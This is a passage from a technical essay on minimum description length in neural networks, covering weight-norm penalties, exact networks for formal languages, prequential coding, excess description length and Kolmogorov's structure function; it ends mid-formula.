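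Weight size is a fairer price when every weight has the same limited precision. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a version that applies one block of layers over and over. All weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum, so none can hold more than a few bits. Most of the information then lies in which weights are not zero. Naming a position among the possible ones takes about log2 n bits when n weights are non-zero, so together they can encode about n log2 n bits. Musat proves that the smallest penalty of any such network that computes a function f, with weights counted in steps of δ, approaches

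K(f) / log2 K(f),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. The ratio of the two tends to 1 as f becomes more complex. If the approximation held at a million bits, a function with a program of that length would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

The proof covers both L1 and L2, but only for the best network for each function. For other networks, the penalty can still be far from the description length. Measured in steps of δ, a weight of 1,000δ adds a million to the L2 penalty, although about ten bits and a sign are enough to encode it.

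### An exact network that L1 and L2 reject

If weight size is a poor measure of a model's length, L1 and L2 should sometimes rank an exact network below one that makes errors. In 2024, Lan and colleagues tested this on the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol. It can't predict when the a's will stop, but after the first b the rest of the string is certain, and the network has to count to predict it.

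They used an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory has gates that control what enters and leaves. They set its weights by hand so that one memory cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. The gates need large weights to be almost completely open or closed, because otherwise the count is gradually lost. Most of the non-zero weights in the memory cell are 127 or twice that. The network gives the right probabilities for any n.

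They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the regularisation and other settings. The best network was right for every n up to 72, but at n = 73 it predicted the end of the string one b too early. The training strings went up to n = 21 and the strings used to choose the best network ran from n = 22 to 71, so it failed almost as soon as n passed the selection range.

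To compare objectives, Lan and colleagues varied the weights of each network along two random directions and calculated the loss at 51 × 51 points. The lowest values they found were:

| Objective | Near the exact network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 (λ = 1) | 2,480 | 163 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 (λ = 1) | 372,000 | 420 |
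| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The trained network scores much better under L1 and L2, while the exact network scores better under MDL. Nearly all of the MDL difference comes from model length, because the two networks predict the training data about equally well. Among the points evaluated around the exact network, MDL was lowest at the exact network itself, while L1 and L2 were lowest at other networks with worse test accuracy. These points cover only a thin slice of the possible weights, so a better network under any of the objectives could lie elsewhere.

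### Six languages and their exact networks

An LSTM needs large weights to count, which put L1 and L2 regularization at a disadvantage. Abudy and colleagues tested free-form recurrent networks, which have no fixed layers and can count with small weights. In their exact network for aⁿbⁿ, the squares of the weights add up to only 15.

The researchers used six languages: aⁿbⁿ; aⁿbⁿcⁿ; Dyck-1, which has correctly matched brackets of one kind; Dyck-2, which has two kinds, as in `[()](([()]))`; nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)); and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The first three need only counters. Dyck-2 and the sums need a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. For each language the researchers had a "golden" network that reproduces the true probabilities of every next symbol, so it is an exact model in the sense used for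 random data.

Each run started from the golden network, and the question was whether the objective would keep it. There were three settings:

- A genetic algorithm changed both weights and architecture. It makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores.
- The same algorithm changed only weights and biases.
- Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusted the weights of three golden networks that allow it.

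The genetic runs compared MDL with L1, L2 and no regularisation. Without regularisation, networks could grow to at most three times the golden network's code length.

The next table gives the results for the first setting. Each cell contains the model length, the code length of the training data and the code length of the test data, all in bits. The training figure is the total for the whole sample, while the test figure is an average over strings, weighted by their true probabilities.

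| Language | Golden | MDL | L1 | L2 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 / 1,532 / 2.94 | 139 / 1,529 / 2.94 | 460 / 1,498 / 2.94* | 600 / 1,515 / 3.27* | 430 / 1,488 / 3.32* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 / 1,484 / 2.94 | 241 / 1,484 / 2.94 | 366 / 1,483 / 2.94 | 602 / 1,477 / 3.03* | 736 / 1,461 / 2.96 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 / 1,544 / 1.77 | 113 / 1,544 / 1.77 | 753 / 1,488 / 1.90* | 1,140 / 1,479 / 1.96* | 353 / 1,506 / 2.03* |
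| Dyck-2 | 579 / 2,122 / 2.32 | 327 / 2,130 / 2.37 | 1,629 / 2,010 / 2.70* | 2,248 / 1,997 / 2.82* | 1,757 / 1,993 / 2.61* |
| Sums | 967 / 2,581 / 3.96 | 431 / 2,581 / 3.94 | 1,268 / 2,540 / 3.99* | 1,200 / 2,561 / 4.01* | 3,004 / 2,477 / 4.23* |
| English | 870 / 2,233 / 4.49 | 414 / 2,232 / 4.57* | 1,215 / 2,209 / 5.05* | 1,330 / 2,202 / 5.43* | 2,625 / 2,142 / 6.25* |

\* Infinite before smoothing.

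On aⁿbⁿ, the search under MDL kept the golden network, which takes 139 bits to state. Under L2, it moved to a 600-bit network that encodes the test data in 11.4% more bits than the optimum. This network encodes the training data in 17 fewer bits than the golden network but takes 461 more bits to state. It still scores better under L2 because the sum of squared weights fell from 15 to about 3.

The other languages show a similar pattern. Every network found under L1, L2 or no regularisation encodes the training data in fewer bits than the golden network, but none does so for the test data. MDL also more than halved the size of the hand-built networks for sums and English, with almost no change in the code length of the training data.

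The asterisks mark networks that gave probability zero to a symbol that then occurred, so their true code length is infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10^−10, which adds about 33 bits each time such a symbol occurs. The 11.4% and the other marked figures therefore depend partly on that choice, and a smaller replacement would have made them worse. The MDL network for English, which also has an asterisk, has a smoothed test score only 2% above the optimum, but the network is not exact and fails as a lossless code.

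When the algorithm could change only weights and biases, the harm from L2 nearly vanished on simple languages. On aⁿbⁿ, L2 produced a network of 268 bits with a test code 0.1% above the optimum, the same as MDL. The gap remained on harder languages, where L2's test code was 11.2% above the optimum for Dyck-2 and 39.3% for English. Much of L2's failure on aⁿbⁿ thus came from the freedom to add units and connections, which L2 penalizes only through the size of their weights.

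Abudy and colleagues could not include MDL in the gradient-descent runs because gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and the length of the fraction code changes in jumps. The weight 1/2 takes 9 bits, while 0.5001 takes 57. Under L1, L2 and no regularisation, gradient descent moved away from the golden weights, and the test code lengths ended between 0.1% and 5% above the optimum. The golden network for Dyck-1 was 0.8% above the optimum in this setting.

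These experiments show that MDL tends to keep a good solution once the search has one. The search may still fail to find one. In earlier work from 2021, Lan and colleagues started from random networks and found networks small enough to prove correct for strings of any length. These solved aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and several other languages, and the one for aⁿbⁿ counts with a single hidden unit. Their search did not find an exact network for Dyck-2.

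### Dyck-2, where the imperfect network was shorter

Abudy and colleagues summarise their results by saying that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but Dyck-2 is an exception in the first setting. The search started with an exact network of 579 bits and ended with an imperfect one of 327 bits. The switch saved 252 model bits and added about 9 bits to the training code, so the imperfect network was the right choice by the MDL criterion.

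The golden network may not be the fairest comparison, because people who build networks by hand have little reason to make them as short as possible. When the algorithm used MDL as its objective and could change only weights and biases, it found a 490-bit network for Dyck-2. That network's code lengths for the training and test data match the golden network's at the published precision.

| Dyck-2 network | Model (bits) | Training data (bits) | Total (bits) | Test code (bits) |
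|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 579 | 2,121.5 | 2,700.5 | 2.32 |
| MDL, weights only | 490 | 2,121.5 | 2,611.5 | 2.32 |
| MDL, weights and architecture | 327 | 2,130.3 | 2,457.3 | 2.37 |

The imperfect network still has the shortest total, but its model is 163 bits shorter than an apparently exact rival's, instead of 252.

Abudy and colleagues don't estimate how much data would reverse the order, but applying the break-even formula to their figures gives a rough answer. The imperfect network needed 8.75 extra bits on the 500 training strings, or 0.0175 per string. At that rate, the golden network would break even with it after about 14,400 strings, and the 490-bit network after about 9,300.

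The true break-even sizes are probably lower. The search chose the imperfect network for its score on those 500 strings, so the network is likely to do worse on others. Its excess on the test data is about 0.05 bits per string, which would lower the break-even sizes to about 5,000 and 3,300 strings. Even these may be too high, because the Dyck-2 test covers only strings of up to ten symbols and could miss errors in deeply nested ones, and because an exact network of fewer than 490 bits may exist.

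A result from 2021 fits this range. Lan and colleagues trained on 20,000 Dyck-2 strings, partly so that the data could justify longer networks. Their exact, hand-built stack network totaled 147,804 bits, against 148,497 for the best network their search found. With that much data, the exact network was better by the MDL criterion, and they attributed the failure to find it to the search. The comparison is loose because the strings came from a grammar with different probabilities and the imperfect network was also different.

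### A code length for transformers

The fraction code works for networks with a few dozen weights, but it is not suited to gradient descent and can miss patterns across weights, such as repeated blocks. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure a model's length that captures every computable pattern and also works with ordinary training.

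They describe any such price as a prior, a probability α(h) for each possible setting h of the weights. The model length is then −log2 α(h), and the total is

−log2 α(h) − log2 p(Y | X; h),

where X are the inputs and Y the labels that the sender wants to transmit. They call a code universal if its shortest total is never more than a constant longer than that of any other two-part code, whatever the data. This requires that some setting of the weights can compute each computable model f, and that the prior charges at most K(f) plus a constant for it.

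No finite transformer meets this condition, because its layers limit how many steps it can compute and its input window limits its memory. Shaw and colleagues therefore define a weaker property for a family of transformers of increasing size. The family's code is asymptotically optimal if its shortest total description length comes within a constant of the universal code's as the limits on time and memory grow.

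They prove that such codes exist for transformer encoders, which read a whole input and classify it. The proof uses a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. They build a transformer whose layers simulate a general-purpose computer, and they store the program for that computer in extra tokens in front of the input. The simulator's weights are the same for every program, so they add only a constant to the description length. A prior can then assign a program of |z| bits a description length of |z| bits, as Kolmogorov complexity does.

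A second theorem gives a version of the model's description length that works with gradient descent. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of one exact value, and adds to the length the KL divergence between that distribution and the prior. A weight that can vary without affecting the predictions adds little, and an unused weight adds nothing if its distribution matches the prior. The prior is a mixture of several bell curves shared by groups of weights, so a network has a short description if its weights cluster around a few values.

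Shaw and colleagues also work out the description length under simpler codes. Suppose the network has room for a program of R bits, and the program it actually contains is |z| bits long. A code that restricts weights to a few values, adapts the number of extra tokens and repeats the same weights in every layer needs about |z| + log2 R bits. A fixed prior with a single Gaussian, which weight decay implies, needs more than one bit for every bit of the program, a version of the overcounting Hutter warned about. Without an adaptive number of tokens, the description length grows with R even if the program is short, and without repeated weights it also grows with the number of layers. It then measures the size of the network more than the complexity of what the network computes.

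These theorems are far from practice. The constant can be large compared with the length of real data, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of large networks and only for the shortest total description length, which training has to find.

Shaw and colleagues tested the differentiable version on parity, the task of deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The transformers trained on 100,000 rows of up to 20 digits and then had to classify rows of 21 to 40 digits.

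| Starting weights | Objective | Model (bits) | Training labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Residual only | not priced | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Differentiable code length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Differentiable code length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective clearly favours the hand-set solution, whose total description length is more than 3,000 times shorter than the trained network's, but gradient descent from random weights did not get close to it. Listing the 100,000 labels without any model would take only 100,000 bits. The trained network classified every training row correctly, but using it to describe the labels took 28 times as many bits as listing them directly.

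To find out why, the researchers used a much smaller network that only has to copy four binary inputs to four outputs. Weights set by hand solved this with a total of 99 bits. When training started from random weights, the result depended on the factor by which it multiplied the model bits. With a factor of 1, the network kept only about 3 model bits, left a residual of 2,640 and got 54% of the outputs right. The shortest total from a random start, 337 bits, came with a factor of 0.01. A factor that is right for comparing finished models can therefore be a poor one for training, at least with this optimiser. Part of the problem seems to be the prior, which had collapsed into a single peak during training, while the hand-set solution needs several narrow peaks, centred on the few values its weights take.

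## Paying for errors while the model learns

A code that sends a network's weights uses bits for every weight, and for large networks the weights take far more bits than the rest of the message. The receiver could instead compute the final weights, because they are fully determined by the starting weights, the training procedure, the random numbers it uses and the training data. But the receiver needs the data to compute the model, and it needs the model to decode the data. The prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") solves this problem by sending the data in small pieces, with the sender and receiver both training on each piece before the next one is sent.

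### The protocol

Suppose Alice has a set of photographs with a label for each, and Bob has only the photographs. They agree beforehand on the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training rule with all its settings, and a seed for the random numbers. For each photograph they then go through the same steps:

1. Alice and Bob each run their own copy of the network on the photograph and get a probability for every possible label.
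2. Alice encodes the true label with those probabilities, which takes −log2 p bits, and sends it.
3. Bob decodes the label with the same probabilities.
4. Both train their copies on the photograph and its label. The copies were identical before this step and go through the same update, so they are identical after it.

The length of the whole message is

L_preq = −Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i; θ_{i−1}),

where x_i is the i-th photograph, y_i is its label, and θ_{i−1} are the weights after training on the labels before it. An untrained network that gives ten labels equal probabilities needs 3.3 bits for each of the first few. As its predictions improve, the labels take fewer bits. Anyone who trains a network in a single pass and records each loss before the update already has this code length, because it is the sum of those losses in bits.

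Bob ends up with all the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent any weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add that he can keep training on the labels for as many further passes as Alice did. Alice doesn't need to send any more bits for this, since Bob already has everything those passes use.

Together, the message and the training program form a program that reproduces the labels exactly from the photographs. Its length depends on how well the network predicts at each stage, and the number of weights affects the length only by affecting those predictions. The starting weights add almost nothing to the length if a random seed generates them. If they come from earlier training on other data, the length doesn't include what the network learned from that data.

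### Laplace's rule on 1,023 zeros

Laplace's rule is a learner simple enough to follow by hand. After n binary symbols, of which n1 were ones, it gives the next symbol a probability of

(n1 + 1) / (n + 2)

of being a one. Grünwald explains the formula as counting frequencies after adding one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the data. A learner that used the raw frequencies would give a one probability zero after seeing two zeros, and the unremarkable sequence 0, 0, 1 would take infinitely many bits.

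Now let the data be 1,023 zeros. The rule gives the first zero a probability of 1/2, the next one 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 1,023/1,024. In the product, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/1,024. The whole sequence therefore takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits.

| Zeros sent | Total so far (bits) | Length of the latest zero (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
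| 3 | 2 | 0.415 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 127 | 7 | 0.011 |
| 511 | 9 | 0.003 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 0.001 |

The first eighth of the file takes seven of the ten bits, and the second half takes one. By the end, the learner predicts zeros with near certainty, so it has in effect learned the rule "always 0", although Alice never stated it. She used most of the bits to encode the early symbols, which the learner could not yet predict well.

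A two-part code for the same data encodes the number of ones first, then their positions. The number of ones can be anything from 0 to 1,023, so encoding it takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits. There are no ones in this data, so the positions take no bits. Grünwald and Roos use a code of this form to specify which variables a regression model includes.

The two totals agree for every sequence, not just this one. Multiplying out Laplace's probabilities for n symbols with k ones gives 1/((n+1) C(n,k)), so both codes take

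log2(n + 1) + log2 C(n,k)

bits. This is the correction table again, for a model that always predicts 0. A single one among the 1,023 symbols would add 10 bits under either code, wherever it stood. If it came last, after 1,022 zeros, Laplace's rule would need all 10 extra bits for that one symbol. If it came first, it would take only one bit itself, but the learner would then need longer to become confident about zeros.

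A learner can also encode the 1,023 zeros in fewer than ten bits. Grünwald considers a variant that adds half an imaginary symbol of each kind, which changes the formula to (n1 + ½)/(n + 1) and reduces the total to 5.8 bits. The learner arrives at practically the same rule, but sooner.

### Regret and the loss curve

Regret is the number of extra bits a learner spends while learning, compared with using the final model from the start:

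R = L_preq − L̂, where L̂ = −Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i; θ*)

and θ* are the final weights. This is the definition that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use for neural networks. Grünwald compares the learner with the model in the family that fits the data best in hindsight. For the 1,023 zeros, that model gives each zero probability 1 and takes no bits, so the regret is 10. The final state of Laplace's rule gives each zero a probability of 1,024/1,025 and would take 1.4 bits for the sequence, so by the first definition the regret is 8.6. For a large network nobody knows the best-fitting weights, and the final ones have to stand in for them.

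On a graph of the bits used for each label against the number of labels sent, the area under the curve is the total code length. A horizontal line marks the average number of bits per label under the final model. The area below the line is the residual length under the final model, and the area between the curve and the line is the regret. The figures below are invented to show this split for 1,000 labels and a final model that uses half a bit per label.

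| Labels | Bits per label when sent | Total (bits) | Below the line (bits) | Above the line (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3 | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| 101–300 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 301–1,000 | 0.5 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| All | | 850 | 500 | 350 |

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that the area above the line is small for two very different kinds of data. The loss curve never falls on random data, and it falls at once on very simple data. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling over a long stretch of data.

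For smooth families with k parameters, regret grows like (k/2) log2 n, the same rate as the number of bits needed to state the parameters in a two-part code. Grünwald credits Rissanen and the statistician A. P. Dawid with finding this independently in 1984, and notes that the general proofs assume a member of the family generated the data. The break-even calculation still applies, because a learner with more regret but a better final model needs fewer bits for every further label.

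### Why the area is only an estimate of model length

The regret takes the same place in the total length of a prequential code as the model length does in a two-part code. It could therefore be read as a model length, and *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) interprets it as the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the data.

But Yang and colleagues object that every bit of the message encodes a label. No part of it encodes the weights, and Bob could not rebuild the network from only the 350 bits above the line in the example. He needs all 850 bits, which also give him the labels.

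*From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues for the estimate from a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity and gives two reasons why the argument isn't rigorous. Up to small terms, the length of the shortest program for the model equals the length of the shortest program for the model and data together, minus the length of the shortest program for the data given the model. Replacing the last two lengths with L_preq and L̂, respectively, gives the regret. But each replacement can exceed the true length by an unknown amount, so their difference can be too high or too low. The theorem also gives no running time for the short program for the model, which matters when measuring what a learner with limited computing power can extract.

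Laplace's rule shows how large the error can be. On 1,023 zeros, its regret grows to 10 bits and the half-symbol variant's grows to 5.8, though both are measured against the same best model, "always 0". Regret therefore depends on how the learner reaches the model as well as on the model itself. It can even be negative, although no description has a negative length. Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and three had negative regret. These three were small networks with such heavy weight decay that they classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

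Requential coding makes the idea more rigorous by giving an explicit code for the model alone. Yang and colleagues also support it by proving that, under certain conditions, regret limits the error on new data.

### Sixty thousand labels in 4,100 bits

In 2018, researchers did not know whether large image classifiers compressed their training labels at all when the description length included the network itself. Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on two standard datasets, MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs). Both have ten classes. The receiver already has the images, so the codes transmit only the labels.

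| Code | MNIST labels (thousand bits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels (thousand bits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, few free parameters | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
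| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are lower bounds because they cover only the weights. Blier and Ollivier took them from other groups' publications, which didn't always give the final loss, so the residual length is missing. Even without it, the accurate networks take more bits than the plain list of labels. In the row with few free parameters, training could move the weights only within a small random subspace, which shortens the model but lowers its accuracy.

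The variational code compresses the labels. Like the differentiable code length for transformers, it gives each weight a distribution. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and comparatively inaccurate, but this doesn't rule out accurate networks that compress their labels.

Results with the prequential code contradict this. On MNIST, it takes 0.07 bits per label with an eight-layer convolutional network, which is also the most accurate model in the table. On CIFAR-10, it takes 0.9 bits per label, about half the length of the variational code, with a test accuracy of 93.3%.

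Blier and Ollivier had not expected the variational code to compress so poorly, since its training directly minimises the description length they were comparing. They suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect, or that independent normal distributions for the weights may be too crude. Another possibility is that even an exact Bayesian code would be longer than the prequential one. They left the question open, and theorems showing that two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes have nearly equal lengths don't settle it, because deep networks generally violate their assumptions.

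Their experiments also showed a weakness of the prequential code. A large network trained on a few hundred images can assign high probability to wrong labels, and encoding the correct labels then takes more bits than a uniform guess would. On CIFAR-10, the best network did better than uniform guessing on new labels after about 1,000 images, but it needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had already used. This delay is known as the catch-up phenomenon. The 5,000 images are a break-even size, with the early losses in place of the extra model length.

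Starting with a simple predictor and switching to the larger one later reduces the bits spent on early errors. Grünwald and Roos describe a code that averages over all possible switching points, so the sender doesn't have to know the best one. For n labels, this code is at most about 2 log2 n bits longer than one that switches at the best point, or about 31 bits for 50,000 labels. Blier and Ollivier found that switching shortened their codes further, even when they switched between copies of one network that had stopped training at different times.

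### Excess description length

Regret is measured against the final model's loss on its own training labels. If a network memorises those labels, its final loss on them is close to zero, and nearly the whole message counts as regret. Donoway and colleagues wanted to count only what helps with new data, so they moved the line on the graph to the loss on a separate test set. Their excess description length is

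EDL = L_preq − n × (test loss),

where n is the number of training examples. Since regret subtracts n times the training loss instead, the two are related by

EDL = regret − n × (generalisation gap),

with the gap measured in bits per example. They coincide when the model does equally well on new and old data. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any setting of the weights could reach, which is seldom known. EDL needs only the losses from the first pass and the final test loss.

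Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, under two assumptions. The training and test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and training must be "population-monotonic", meaning that no update is expected to raise the loss on new data from that distribution. Alice encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so the label's expected code length is the network's loss on new data at that moment. On average, EDL is therefore the sum, over all examples, of that loss minus the final network's loss on new data. Because no update is expected to raise this loss, no term in the sum is negative in expectation.

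In practice, early stopping or small enough steps can satisfy the monotonicity condition. Training far past the best stopping point violates it, as do learning rates so large that the loss oscillates. EDL can then be negative. Even when the assumptions hold, a single measurement can fall slightly below zero by chance.

Random labels are a natural test of EDL. If each of 1,000 labels is picked at random from ten classes, no learner can expect to encode them in fewer than 3,322 bits. A sensible final model needs the same number of bits for 1,000 new labels, so EDL is zero. A network that memorises the original labels has a regret of about 3,322 bits, but EDL is meant to reflect that it has learned nothing about new ones.

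The proof that EDL is zero assumes a learner that keeps its predictions uniform. Donoway and colleagues argue that EDL is still about zero for networks that memorise, but this requires the network to stay properly uncertain about new inputs. Suppose memorising has instead made it overconfident, so that new labels take 5 bits each. If the first pass took 3,322 bits, EDL is 3,322 − 5,000 = −1,678. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such training isn't population-monotonic. In practice one would stop training earlier.

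### One example, many bits

Donoway and colleagues also use EDL to examine how much one example can teach. Their learner considers m rules equally likely, and one example eliminates all but one of them. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls by log2 m bits, even if the label is only a yes or a no. They put the example's contribution to EDL at log2 |Y| bits, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. In general, they put it at no more than the smaller of log2 |Y| and log2 m.

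The exact figure holds when only one rule fits the example and the same number of rules predict each label. These conditions are stricter than they look, because together they imply that there are as many labels as rules, so log2 |Y| equals log2 m.

The general limit holds only on average. Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 equally likely deterministic rules for predicting a yes-or-no label. If only one rule predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding a "yes" takes 10 bits and seeing it removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. If half the rules predict "yes", encoding it takes one bit and seeing it eliminates half the rules. Whenever the rules are deterministic and equally likely at the start, the number of bits needed to encode a label equals the number of bits of uncertainty it removes. A yes-or-no label can therefore provide 10 bits of information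 about the rule, but only when it is very improbable, and the average is never above one bit.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of how useful the example is. A language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could answer "4", call it a simple addition problem, or reply "2 × 2". If these are the only candidates and are equally likely, specifying one takes about 1.6 bits, yet an example that shows which kind of answer is wanted can improve every later answer.

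### Elicited and taught abilities

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish whether fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. The two can look alike because the model may fail at the task beforehand in both cases. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power could bring out a dangerous ability that is already there.

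One proposed way to test whether a model already has an ability is to fine-tune it on training sets of different sizes and plot the excess description length (EDL) per example. If the model already has the ability, a few examples are enough to identify it and the rest add little EDL, so the curve falls from the start. If the model has to learn the ability, the curve rises at first.

The rise comes from a simplified task with K separate facts. A label takes Δ extra bits whenever its fact is new to the learner, and each example involves a random fact. With few examples, almost every label is a surprise, but almost every test question would be too, so the test loss is high and little counts as learned. EDL per example is

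(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

For 100 facts, this gives 0.05Δ at 10 examples, a peak of 0.30Δ at about 179, and 0.10Δ at 1,000. A researcher whose smallest training set had 200 examples would see only the decline, and could mistake a taught ability for an elicited one.

Donoway and colleagues present such models as illustrations and refer to a companion paper for the evidence. They report that the two patterns appeared in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model multiplication first changed a related task from the taught pattern to the elicited one and cut the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Randomly permuting the labels brought EDL close to zero.

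A model may quickly learn the format of an answer, such as beginning with "The answer is", while still getting the answers wrong. This can distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### Training rule and order

A prequential code length depends on both the learner and the data. Donoway and colleagues give the example of two runs that differ only in learning rate, with one rate a tenth of the other. Both runs may reach the same final model, but the slower one needs more bits during training, so its regret and EDL are higher. A long code can therefore result from complex data or a badly chosen learning rate, and the total alone doesn't show which. Blier and Ollivier saw this effect on CIFAR-10, where the same basic architecture gave a shorter code once they added batch normalisation and altered copies of the training images.

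A neural network's total description length generally also depends on the order of the examples, while Laplace's rule gives the same total for any order of the same symbols. If the examples are independent, the expected length is the same in every order, so Donoway and colleagues advise comparing runs on one fixed order or averaging over several.

Averaging doesn't help when the order within each example changes the task. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes transformers trained on records of chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came before the final board position, which a simple procedure can work out from them. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to predict moves that would lead to it. Both formats contained the same information, and with unlimited computing power their shortest descriptions would differ by at most a constant. At larger computing budgets,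 the format that began with the position had both a longer residual and a greater estimated model length.

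## Which errors are noise and which are structure

A model's description length includes the bits needed to correct each prediction error, whatever caused it. The cause matters for improving the model, because some errors would remain after any improvement, while adding one more rule would remove others.

### Randomness, missed regularities and exceptions

Some errors come from true randomness. Suppose a file contains some text and the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. One model describes the text in 5,000 bits, including its own length, and another needs 4,000. Both need another 1,000 bits for the tosses, so the totals are 6,000 and 5,000. The difference is 1,000 bits with or without the tosses, but the percentage saved depends on how many tosses there are. The second description is 20% shorter than the first with no tosses, 17% shorter with 1,000, and only 0.1% shorter with a million.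 The difference is unaffected by the tosses only if both models give heads and tails equal probabilities, since a model that has learned a false pattern needs extra bits for them.

Some errors follow a rule that the model lacks. Suppose a model mispredicts 100 of 10,000 binary symbols, and a table of the errors takes 816 bits. If the errors fall on every hundredth symbol, a short rule can replace the table. The rule takes about 20 bits for the interval and starting point, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to flip those symbols.

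An isolated exception takes about the same number of bits in the model as in the residual. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". In a dictionary of 5,000 verbs, a correction in the residual has to identify the verb, which takes 12.3 bits, and spell its past tense, which takes 18.8 bits for four letters. A clause in the model that turns "go" into "went" must contain the same 31 bits, so moving the exception there changes the total only by a small overhead.

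If a model forms every past tense by adding "-ed", it needs a correction each time "went" occurs. Adding a clause for "went" to the model would replace one correction in a dictionary that lists the word once, but 300 in a novel that uses it 300 times. An exception that recurs is therefore a regularity the model has missed, though one with a very narrow scope.

A pattern in the errors shows that the model missed something, but failing to find one doesn't show that the errors are random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that rules out a general proof of randomness. Any given formal system has a limit L, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L, even though nearly all long strings do.

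### Kolmogorov's structure function

Even the shortest possible total doesn't determine which bits describe rules and which describe noise. In a talk in 1974, Kolmogorov presented a function that shows how the division can vary. He took a model of a string x to be any finite set S of strings that contains x. A receiver who has S can recover x from its position in a list of the members, which takes log2 |S| bits. The description length is then K(S) + log2 |S|, where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. The structure function gives the shortest residual for each limit k on the model's length:

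Φ(k) = min { log2 |S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ k }.

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) explains the distinction between noise and structure with a coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other. Suppose 10,000 tosses give 3,333 zeros and 6,667 ones. The table compares four sets that contain this sequence, leaving out a small constant for the program and for the number of tosses.

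| Set used as the model | Model (bits) | Residual (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 10,000 tosses | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Those with 3,333 zeros | 13 | 9,176 | 9,189 |
| Those with 3,333 zeros and the same first 5,000 tosses | 4,604 | 4,585 | 9,189 |
| The sequence itself | 9,189 | 0 | 9,189 |

Stating the number of zeros adds 13 bits to the model and removes 824 from the residual. After that, each bit added to the model removes only one bit from the residual, because the additions copy individual tosses. The last three rows therefore have the same total, though one model is 13 bits long and another contains the entire sequence.

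Kolmogorov considered a string random in a positive sense if Φ reaches this one-for-one slope at a small k, as it does here. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that every curve within some obvious constraints is the structure function of some string. They also prove that, for each limit on model length, the model with the shortest total description length fits the data best, even if the true source is not among the candidates.

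A set S fits the data x well if x is a typical member of S, meaning that someone who knows S still needs about log2 |S| bits to identify x. By this definition, even the true source can fit badly. If 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up 0, the set of all sequences of that length correctly describes how the data arose, but it fits badly because "all zeros" identifies the sequence in far fewer than 100,000 bits.

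### Sophistication

When several rows tie for the minimal total, the usual choice is the one with the shortest model, which for the coin has 13 bits. That model's residual must look random, because a program that shortened it would make the whole description shorter than the shortest program for x, which is impossible.

Koppel named the length of this model the sophistication of the string in 1988. He used programs that halt on every input instead of sets, which makes little difference. If P is such a program and D is the input from which it produces x, the sophistication is

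soph_c(x) = min { |P| : P(D) = x and |P| + |D| ≤ K(x) + c },

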